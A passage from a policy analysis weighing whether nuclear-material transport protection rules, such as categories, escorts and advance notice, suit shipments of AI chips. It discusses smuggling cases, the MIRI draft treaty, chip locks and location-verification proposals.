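Two kilograms of plutonium are as dangerous now as they were in the 1970s, so the nuclear table could stay almost unchanged. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate from a 2024 study of language models that the number needed falls by two-thirds each year. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) also expect thresholds to fall as algorithms improve, but give no rate.

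If a threefold yearly improvement continued and the table had to keep covering the same abilities, the Category I boundary would fall from 390 H100-equivalents to 130 after one year, 43 after two and 14 after three. A lorry carrying two eight-chip servers would then need the same escorts as a plutonium convoy. Progress can also come in jumps. The 2024 study attributes a 7.2-fold saving to a single invention, the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models. A similar jump would cut the boundary from 390 to 54 at once.

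MIRI's draft treaty prohibits research on more efficient training methods, which produces these savings, and sets its limit of 10^24 operations deliberately low to leave a margin for progress that happens anyway. A table for transport alone would not slow this progress, so its thresholds would need regular revision. Treaty amendments are far too slow for that. The 2005 Amendment took almost eleven years to enter into force, and over that time a threefold yearly saving would compound to more than 100,000-fold.

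The MIRI draft has a faster procedure, in which the director-general of a technical body could change the thresholds immediately if delay would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Shippers would find this hard to plan around, since a load could change category after the contract is signed but before it departs. Revising the thresholds on a fixed date each year, with exceptions for emergencies, would suit transport better.

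The diffusion rule instead raised its allowance for an approved company eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, because the bureau wanted to keep these companies about a year behind the largest training clusters, which were growing. Thresholds should rise with the state of the art if the aim is to keep a rival from catching up, but fall if it is to keep a particular ability out of a thief's hands. Guards on a lorry mainly serve the second aim, so a protection table should probably follow the falling figure, even though that brings more shipments into the top category every year.

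Ageing complicates the categories further. Scher and colleagues put the working life of an AI chip at typically only a few years, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Old chips are worth less to buyers who can get newer ones, so thieves who want to resell them must do so quickly. But a working H100 performs as many operations a second in its fifth year as in its first, and each operation achieves more as algorithms improve. A regulator should therefore not lower the category of a used load merely because its price has fallen. The MIRI draft is stricter, treating broken and surplus chips as functional until officials have certified their destruction.

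### Small lots that add up

Several small consignments of chips can form a large cluster after delivery. The nuclear table has the same problem with repeated shipments, but someone must bring nuclear material together in one place, whereas chips can work together over a network. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, could let separate groups of around 5,000 chips take part in a single large run. They conclude that inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small data centres.

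Both existing approaches address the accumulation of small lots better than the nuclear table does. The diffusion rule set its limit at 1,700 H100-equivalents per buyer per calendar year, counting deliveries from all exporters, and the buyer had to certify that an order would not exceed it. The MIRI draft forbids owners to combine small lots into a larger cluster outside monitored facilities. It also asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, though it says few loose chips are likely to remain unaccounted for.

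A transport table could borrow the yearly count. If a buyer received five loads of 100 H100-equivalents within a year, the regulator would treat the fourth and fifth as Category I, because the fourth brings the total above 390. This makes sense for deliveries that accumulate in one warehouse, but thieves may rob several buyers, so a count of chips already missing would be more useful against them. For its own purposes, the diffusion rule stopped counting lost chips toward a country's allowance. For physical protection, lost chips should count more heavily, since someone else may be using them.

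### The ordinary trade in the top category

Category I nuclear shipments are rare, so the recommendations can include the use of a dedicated ship. Category I shipments of AI chips could be far more common. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. If each counted as one H100-equivalent and travelled in a load of exactly 390, that would make about 52,000 Category I shipments. Real loads vary, and a chip may travel several times between the factory and its final rack.

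Most of this trade seems to go to large buyers. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, which order in bulk. A data centre with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would need about 550 GB200 racks. At three racks to a lorry, that is more than 180 deliveries, all in Category I. If every delivery needed guards, a control centre and separate permission to depart, regulators would soon approve convoys routinely and give less attention to the unusual ones.

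The US Bureau of Industry and Security described 1,700 H100-equivalents a year for one buyer as too little to present a significant national security risk, at least outside the restricted countries. The illustrative table, however, puts less than a quarter of that amount in its top category. The bureau was concerned with the most advanced models, and its rule controlled model weights only if training took more than 10^26 operations. At the speed assumed above, 1,700 H100s would need almost two years to perform that many.

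Raising the Category I boundary to 3,900 H100-equivalents, which corresponds to 10^25 operations in 30 days, would remove most of the burden. A Category I load would then need about 22 GB200 racks, which weigh well over a tonne each and together are more than most lorries can carry. Category I would apply mainly to aircraft, ships and warehouses, and ordinary lorries would be in Category II. However, the possible loss from a single lorry would be larger, up to several times 10^24 operations in a month. This is probably the better table for a government that considers the MIRI limit too cautious, but not for one that accepts the limit, because a single theft could then exceed it.

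### Whether locked chips could drop a category

Making the cargo less useful to a thief could also reduce the burden. Strongly irradiated fuel may drop one category, and a similar reduction might apply to chips that cannot compute until unlocked. The manufacturer would lock them before shipping, and the receiver would get the code only after checking the delivery.

To qualify, chips would need a lock that keeps working after they are stolen. Switching them off would not be enough, because chips in a crate are already off and a thief could plug them in. The MIRI draft does accept verified power-off, but for chips in monitored buildings, where inspectors can keep checking.

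| | Irradiated fuel | Locked chips |
|---|---|---|
| Source of protection | Radiation from the material itself | A mechanism in the chip or its firmware |
| When it hinders a thief | During the theft | After the theft |
| How it weakens | Gradually and predictably, as radioactivity decays | Suddenly, when someone finds a flaw, and for every chip with the same design |
| How a regulator checks it | By measuring the dose rate | By expert testing, which may miss a flaw |
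| Who can defeat it | People who accept the dose, or have shielding | People with skill, equipment and time |

The second row affects the guards' task. Radiation hinders thieves while they handle the fuel, but a lock doesn't give a response force more time to reach the lorry. A lock works by making the cargo less worth stealing, and only if the thieves know about it. It doesn't protect against sabotage, and it leaves the parts valuable. Someone might remove and reuse each AI chip's high-bandwidth memory, which has been under separate US export controls since December 2024.

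The last row is the main difficulty, because a chip lock may have to resist months of work in a laboratory, while a barrier on a lorry has to last for minutes. Scher and Thiergart identify the chip's private key, a secret number stored inside it, as the main weakness of systems that report a chip's location, because anyone who extracts the key can forge the reports. A lock that depended on a stored key would face the same threat. They describe a stronger design, in which a secure processor controls the AI chip inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They estimated in 2024 that designing and testing one version could take less than two years, after which manufacturers could retrofit it to existing chips.

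In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress toward such mechanisms. They expected versions able to withstand competent State attackers to take another two to five years to develop, although less secure ones might be possible within months. Retrofitting could take one to two years more. They thought current security features probably contain flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about chips that need a renewable licence to keep working, but mainly as a way to reduce the number of inspectors at monitored sites.

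A reduction in category therefore seems defensible only against some adversaries. Criminals who want to resell the chips would lose most of their profit if buyers knew that the locks worked. A State that wanted the chips for its own laboratories could spend a year studying one stolen sample and then unlock the rest. If the design basis threat includes thieves backed by such a State, the load should stay in its full category. The IAEA's guide is similarly cautious about irradiated fuel.

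A government that allowed the reduction would need conditions that the nuclear rule does not need. The code should travel separately from the load, and no single employee should be able to release it. An independent laboratory should have tried to break the lock. The reduction should be at most one category, and it should end on the day anyone demonstrates a way to break the lock, even for loads already on the road. The carrier therefore needs a plan for sending guards to a convoy that left without them.

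## Whether the transport rules suit AI chip shipments

The nuclear transport rules assume that the shipper, the carrier and the governments along the route all want the material to arrive. They are meant to prevent theft and sabotage, while safeguards address States that divert their own material.

A seller or buyer can also divert AI chips by lying about where they are going. Escorts cannot prevent this, because the shipment arrives where that person planned. Whether the nuclear rules suit chips therefore depends on who diverts them and at what point in the journey.

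### How chips reach forbidden buyers

Chips can reach a forbidden buyer in three main ways.

| Route | What happens | Effect of an escort | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft on the way | Someone takes the load from the carrier | Could prevent it | The load does not arrive |
| False end user | The exporter names a customer who will not keep the chips | None | A check on the customer before export, or on the site soon after |
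| Resale after delivery | A genuine customer sells the chips on | None, because the journey is over | Repeated checks at the site |

The best documented recent case involves false end users. In October 2026 American authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to smuggle servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that he allegedly told manufacturers his customers were in Malaysia and Singapore, where exporters needed no licence, and that freight forwarders then sent the servers on to China. No court has yet tested these claims.

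One purchase order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. If each server had the usual eight chips, the shipment contained 216 H100s, which is Category II in the illustrative table. At the same price per server, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s, five times what the American diffusion rule would have allowed one buyer in a year. This estimate is rough because some of the chips were older A100s.

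The nuclear transport rules would have done little to stop this shipment. An escort would have brought the servers safely to Kuala Lumpur, where the supposed customer would have confirmed receipt. Under the Convention's definition, international transport ends at the receiver's facility, so the trip to China would have been a new, undeclared shipment. American nuclear licences require consent before an importer sends material to another country, but a smuggler would ignore that requirement.

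A larger case suggests that checks after delivery can also fail. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, over at least $2.5 billion of servers. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that the group allegedly used fake equipment to mislead an American inspector. One of the accused, a co-founder of the company, pleaded not guilty (NDTV Profit, *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*). If the allegation is true, an inspector who only counts boxes can be fooled, so inspectors need to confirm the identity of the chips inside.

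Prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over illegal exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. This charge, too, concerns illegal export rather than robbery.

These cases show that deception can move chips on a large scale. At the price in the Lui order, the two American cases together come to roughly 80,000 H100s, or about 0.4% of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's estimate. Investigators will have missed some smuggling, so the true share could be considerably higher. The cases are no guide to how often thieves steal chips from lorries, because export prosecutors look for illegal exports and the police would probably treat a robbed lorry as ordinary cargo crime.

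### The transfer rules in the MIRI draft

The closest existing proposal to a set of transport rules for chips is in articles V and VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. The treaty is mainly designed to guard against a State that secretly keeps chips for a forbidden project. An international technical body would track every AI chip from the factory until it is installed in a declared facility, and any production the body could not track would have to stop.

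Both governments would coordinate an international transfer with the technical body, in roughly this order:

1. At least 14 days before the chips move, the government notifies the technical body.
2. The body approves or refuses the transfer.
3. The sending and receiving governments agree the routing, custody and receipt with the body.
4. Inspectors may observe the transfer, and governments must give them access to transport hubs.
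5. The receiving government enters the chips in its register of large clusters, with serial numbers where available. It updates the register at least every 90 days.

The body may also demand chain-of-custody records, which show who held the chips at each stage. The Convention has counterparts to only some of these rules.

| Subject | The Convention | The MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo covered | Categories I to III and larger loads of natural uranium, in international transport | Any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international |
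| Notice | To States on the route, "in advance" | To the technical body, at least 14 days before |
| Permission | Each exporting State decides | The technical body must approve |
| Guards | Escorts for Category I, and guards or electronic surveillance for Categories I and II in storage | None specified |
| Handover | Sender, receiver and carrier agree the time, place and procedure | Both governments coordinate custody and receipt with the body |
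| Custody records | None required | The body may demand them |
| Countries outside the treaty | Exports allowed with assurances | Presumption of denial |
| Checks | No inspections | Inspectors may observe transfers and visit transport hubs |
| Exceptional cases | Notice after a theft or credible threat | Emergency transfers may go first, with notice and verification afterwards |

Most of the draft's transfer rules resemble safeguards more than physical protection. The 14 days match the two weeks' notice that a State normally gives the IAEA before packing nuclear material for export. Under the rules, an international body would know where the chips are and whether they have arrived, but a driver whose lorry is under attack would get no help from them. Scher and colleagues leave many details to annexes they have not written, where negotiators could add protection levels.

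The notice rule is also too broad because it has no minimum quantity, although the same article lets owners keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Under a literal reading, a university sending one AI chip to another campus would need international approval two weeks ahead. Negotiators could exempt loads below Category III of the illustrative table, as long as officials still watched for small loads that added up to a large quantity.

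The draft would have worked better than the Convention for the 27 servers. The buyer in Kuala Lumpur would have needed a declared facility, because the servers' 216 H100s exceed the limit of 16. Inspectors could have checked whether the servers reached it, and the next register would have shown a gap. This assumes that Malaysia was a party and kept an honest register. If the register was false, another party that suspected cheating could request a challenge inspection under the draft.

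### Who answers for a missing chip

A less intrusive proposal relies on the companies that handle the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that an international AI agency had found compliant with its safety rules.

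Belfield proposes introducing controls on AI chips in four stages. Governments would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its transfers in a registry. Second, they would add a chain of custody and random audits. Third, they would require security features on the chips. Fourth, they would withhold chips from countries outside the arrangement. The first registry could work with reports from as few as six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

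Under the chain of custody, the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip, so each company has a reason to check the next company before handing over the chips. Similarly, in nuclear transport, the sender, receiver and carrier agree where responsibility passes. But the chip registry would continue after delivery, until the chip is destroyed.

This incentive is weak if the last holder is a shell company with no assets. In the alleged Lui scheme, the last holder in a registry might have been a customer in Malaysia whom the authorities could not locate or fine. Regulators could address this by keeping the seller responsible until an independent person had confirmed that the chips were installed. The seller would then check unknown buyers much more carefully.

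Belfield expects random audits to be enough, because a data centre that can train the most advanced models needs a very large number of chips. If 50 of a site's 1,000 servers are missing, an auditor who checks 60 at random has about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is gone. But if 27 of 12,500 are missing, the auditor has to check about 1,400 for the same chance. Random audits can therefore catch large diversions but are poor at catching one the size of the load that allegedly went through Kuala Lumpur.

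A government can accept some small losses of chips if its controls are aimed only at the largest training runs. If it also worries about small numbers of chips, as the Bureau of Industry and Security does for certain countries, it would need a complete count at the sites with the highest risk.

### What the United States requires now

US rules for chips sold to China already include an element of physical protection. Since January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security has considered sales of Nvidia's H200 chips case by case, and it receives a description of the recipient's physical security measures. This is a weaker check than the written government assurances that the NRC requires for nuclear exports.

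Critics object that the American government cannot enforce such conditions after export. An American official can enter a Chinese data centre only with China's consent. If security there were poor, the bureau could refuse the next licence or punish the exporter, but it could not bring the chips back. The measures also concern the recipient's site, so they add little protection during transport. The rule now governs little trade. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Nvidia said on its latest earnings call that it had stopped selling licensed H200s.

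The US government has also begun to close the route through third countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A licence requirement lets officials examine the customer, but a smuggler could still get a licence with false papers.

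Congress may soon require checks on where exported chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports that by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The act was not yet law at that date.

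*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the version of the Act that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits". Rehman argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, since a company that knows the date can arrange the site beforehand. Rehman claims no legal experience, but this argument does not require any. The alleged use of fake equipment in the Super Micro case also supports it.

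The committee's text gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, and the department has to do so only "to the maximum extent practicable". The Convention has a similar qualification, which allows wide variation between countries. A single department applying one law should be more consistent, but it could still choose the mechanism that costs the industry least.

### What location checks can establish

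The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review interview, notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

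Nvidia's own actions have since weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence tool, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about 0.5% of the world's frontier chips by Epoch AI's count. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties.

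Fleet Intelligence is a program that runs on the customer's servers, not a tracker built into the chip, as World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains. It collects basic data about the chips and their servers, which customers can use as evidence in American audits. This mainly helps honest customers prove they comply. A dishonest customer could leave the program off the servers it planned to sell, so auditors have to compare the number of chips the program detects with the number the customer received.

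Belfield describes a check that is harder to cheat, which measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 2 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 200 km each way. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would need at least 25 milliseconds. (Belfield puts the extra delay for a chip moved from Europe to China at a few microseconds, but it would be tens of milliseconds.) Delaying the answer only makes the chip seem further away, so a smuggler has to extract the chip's secret key and let another machine near the server answer. Scher and Thiergart identify this weakness.

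Chips in a crate have no power, so they cannot be located during transport by sending them a message. If a chip does not respond in the first weeks, the lorry could be late, the building could still have no electricity, or the servers could be in another country. The nuclear rule that the receiver should promptly report non-arrival is useful here. A regulator could set a date by which every chip must respond from its declared site, and start an investigation the next day if any did not.

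### The case for copying the nuclear rules

The argument for giving chip shipments escorts, advance notices and assurances depends on four claims:

- a stolen load of chips could do serious harm;
- thieves are likely enough to target chips on the road;
- the nuclear measures would stop them;
- the benefit is worth the money, the delay and the loss of secrecy.

The harm is plausible for loads in Category I of the illustrative table. But an adversary may not need to possess any chips. The Standard reports that some Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad, and guarding a lorry achieves less if the same company can legally rent the chips once they arrive. The nuclear rules don't cover remote use, because nobody can use plutonium remotely.

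Governments can restrict remote use separately, and the American government has started to. Eastland describes the November rule as a first step towards blocking Chinese firms from clusters large enough to train advanced models. The AI Overwatch Act, in the same defence package, also has provisions on remote access. Such restrictions could make physical protection more important, because a company that can no longer rent chips has more reason to obtain them illegally.

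It is much harder to show that chips are at risk in transit. The known prosecutions concern deception, and commercial incentives already work reasonably well against theft. A company that loses 27 servers loses $7.6 million, so it or its insurer will probably pay for locks, tracking and perhaps guards. The same incentives work badly against diversion, because a seller whose customer sends the chips on to China has already been paid.

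The best counterargument is that robbery would become relatively more attractive if better checks made false end users harder to invent. Koopmanschap and Barten add that obtaining chips during transport becomes easier as the number needed for a dangerous model falls. Both points support collecting reports of chip thefts, so that governments can see if robbery increases, but neither shows that governments should pay for escorts now.

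Escorts would protect chip shipments only against theft and sabotage. Advance notices would help prevent diversion if they reached a government that would check the buyer, but notifying only the buyer would do nothing when the buyer is involved in the diversion.

Assurances have the same limit. World Journal, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia is asking cloud customers to promise not to install chips in restricted places or let restricted companies use them remotely. A false end user would readily sign such a promise. A government's assurance is more reliable, because the government would risk its country's access to chips by breaking it. But the government would have to supervise its importers, which costs money and may annoy a profitable industry, so its promise would still need some independent check, as such promises do for plutonium.

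The most obvious objection is the cost of escorts, because so many ordinary deliveries would be in Category I. Keeping records is much cheaper to scale up, since a database of 20 million chips is small by commercial standards. The supply chain also starts in very few places. Belfield notes that many of its steps have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

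That concentration helps less further along the supply chain. The American cases involve a server maker, a small computer company and freight forwarders, which all handle chips after they leave the factory. A registry that only the largest companies had to update would have missed some of the places where chips were allegedly diverted. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could not trace about 4.5 million frontier chips to a named company, and that it attributes about 1.1 million of those to China. Better records of new shipments would not locate these chips, but they would slow the growth in untraced chips.

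If a server has a working life of four years, a two-week wait for approval would use up only about 1% of it, worth $73,000 for the load of 27 servers. Exporters could avoid most of that cost by sending the notice while the servers were still in production.

Companies have a stronger complaint about secrecy. A registry of chip transfers would reveal how fast each company was expanding and where, and a leaked timetable would help thieves. Belfield recalls that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets. AI companies could lobby against a chip registry for the same reason.

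The nuclear practice of telling each recipient only what it needs to know would help keep shipment information confidential. A customs officer, for example, needs the serial numbers but not the buyer's plans. According to Scher and Thiergart, checks based on response times could reveal only a chip's general location. Confidentiality would be harder to protect under the MIRI draft, because a body answering to both the United States and China would receive notice of every transfer. Negotiators would need to decide which staff could see each company's records and what would happen to anyone who leaked them.

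### Ordinary trade and transfers under a treaty

For ordinary chip shipments, the evidence favours copying the nuclear system's records of who holds each load and leaving most of the guarding to the owners. An exporter should confirm the buyer's site before shipment. Someone independent of the buyer should confirm that the chips have arrived and been installed, and later checks should be unannounced. Governments might still require escorts for exceptional loads, such as an aircraft carrying several thousand of the newest chips, because losing such a load would matter to other countries as well as to the owner.

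Under a treaty like the MIRI draft, the case for guards is much stronger. Countries outside the treaty could no longer buy chips legally, so some might sponsor thefts, and planners would have to prepare for well-equipped, state-backed thieves. The draft also gives governments 120 days to move all but the smallest clusters into declared facilities, which would put many chips in transit at the same time.

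Moving a million chips in lorry loads of 390 H100-equivalents would take about 2,560 loads, or 21 a day if departures were spread evenly over the 120 days. Each transfer would also need 14 days' notice, which would raise the rate to about 24 a day over the remaining time. This seems manageable if many countries shared the work, but not if most of the loads started in one or two. Leaving large data centres in place under monitoring would reduce the traffic. Scher and colleagues also consider starting with sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they warn that a staged approach would give States more time to hide chips.

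A convoy carrying chips under a treaty could face threats from both thieves and the State guarding it. The State's guards could protect the chips from thieves, but they would not reassure other governments if the State itself wanted to keep the chips. To provide that reassurance, international inspectors would need to record the serial numbers and seal the containers at departure, then check the numbers and seals on arrival. The nuclear system gives guarding and inspection to different people under different agreements. With chips, the guards and inspectors would have to work on the same convoy and agree beforehand who could stop it.

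The emergency exception would need the tightest wording. A government may move chips for safety or security reasons and notify the technical body "as soon as practicable", after which the body verifies what happened. A flood or an armed attack could justify this, but a government planning to hide chips could also claim an emergency. To guard against this, the rules could still require a list of serial numbers before departure and give inspectors access to the new site within a fixed number of hours.
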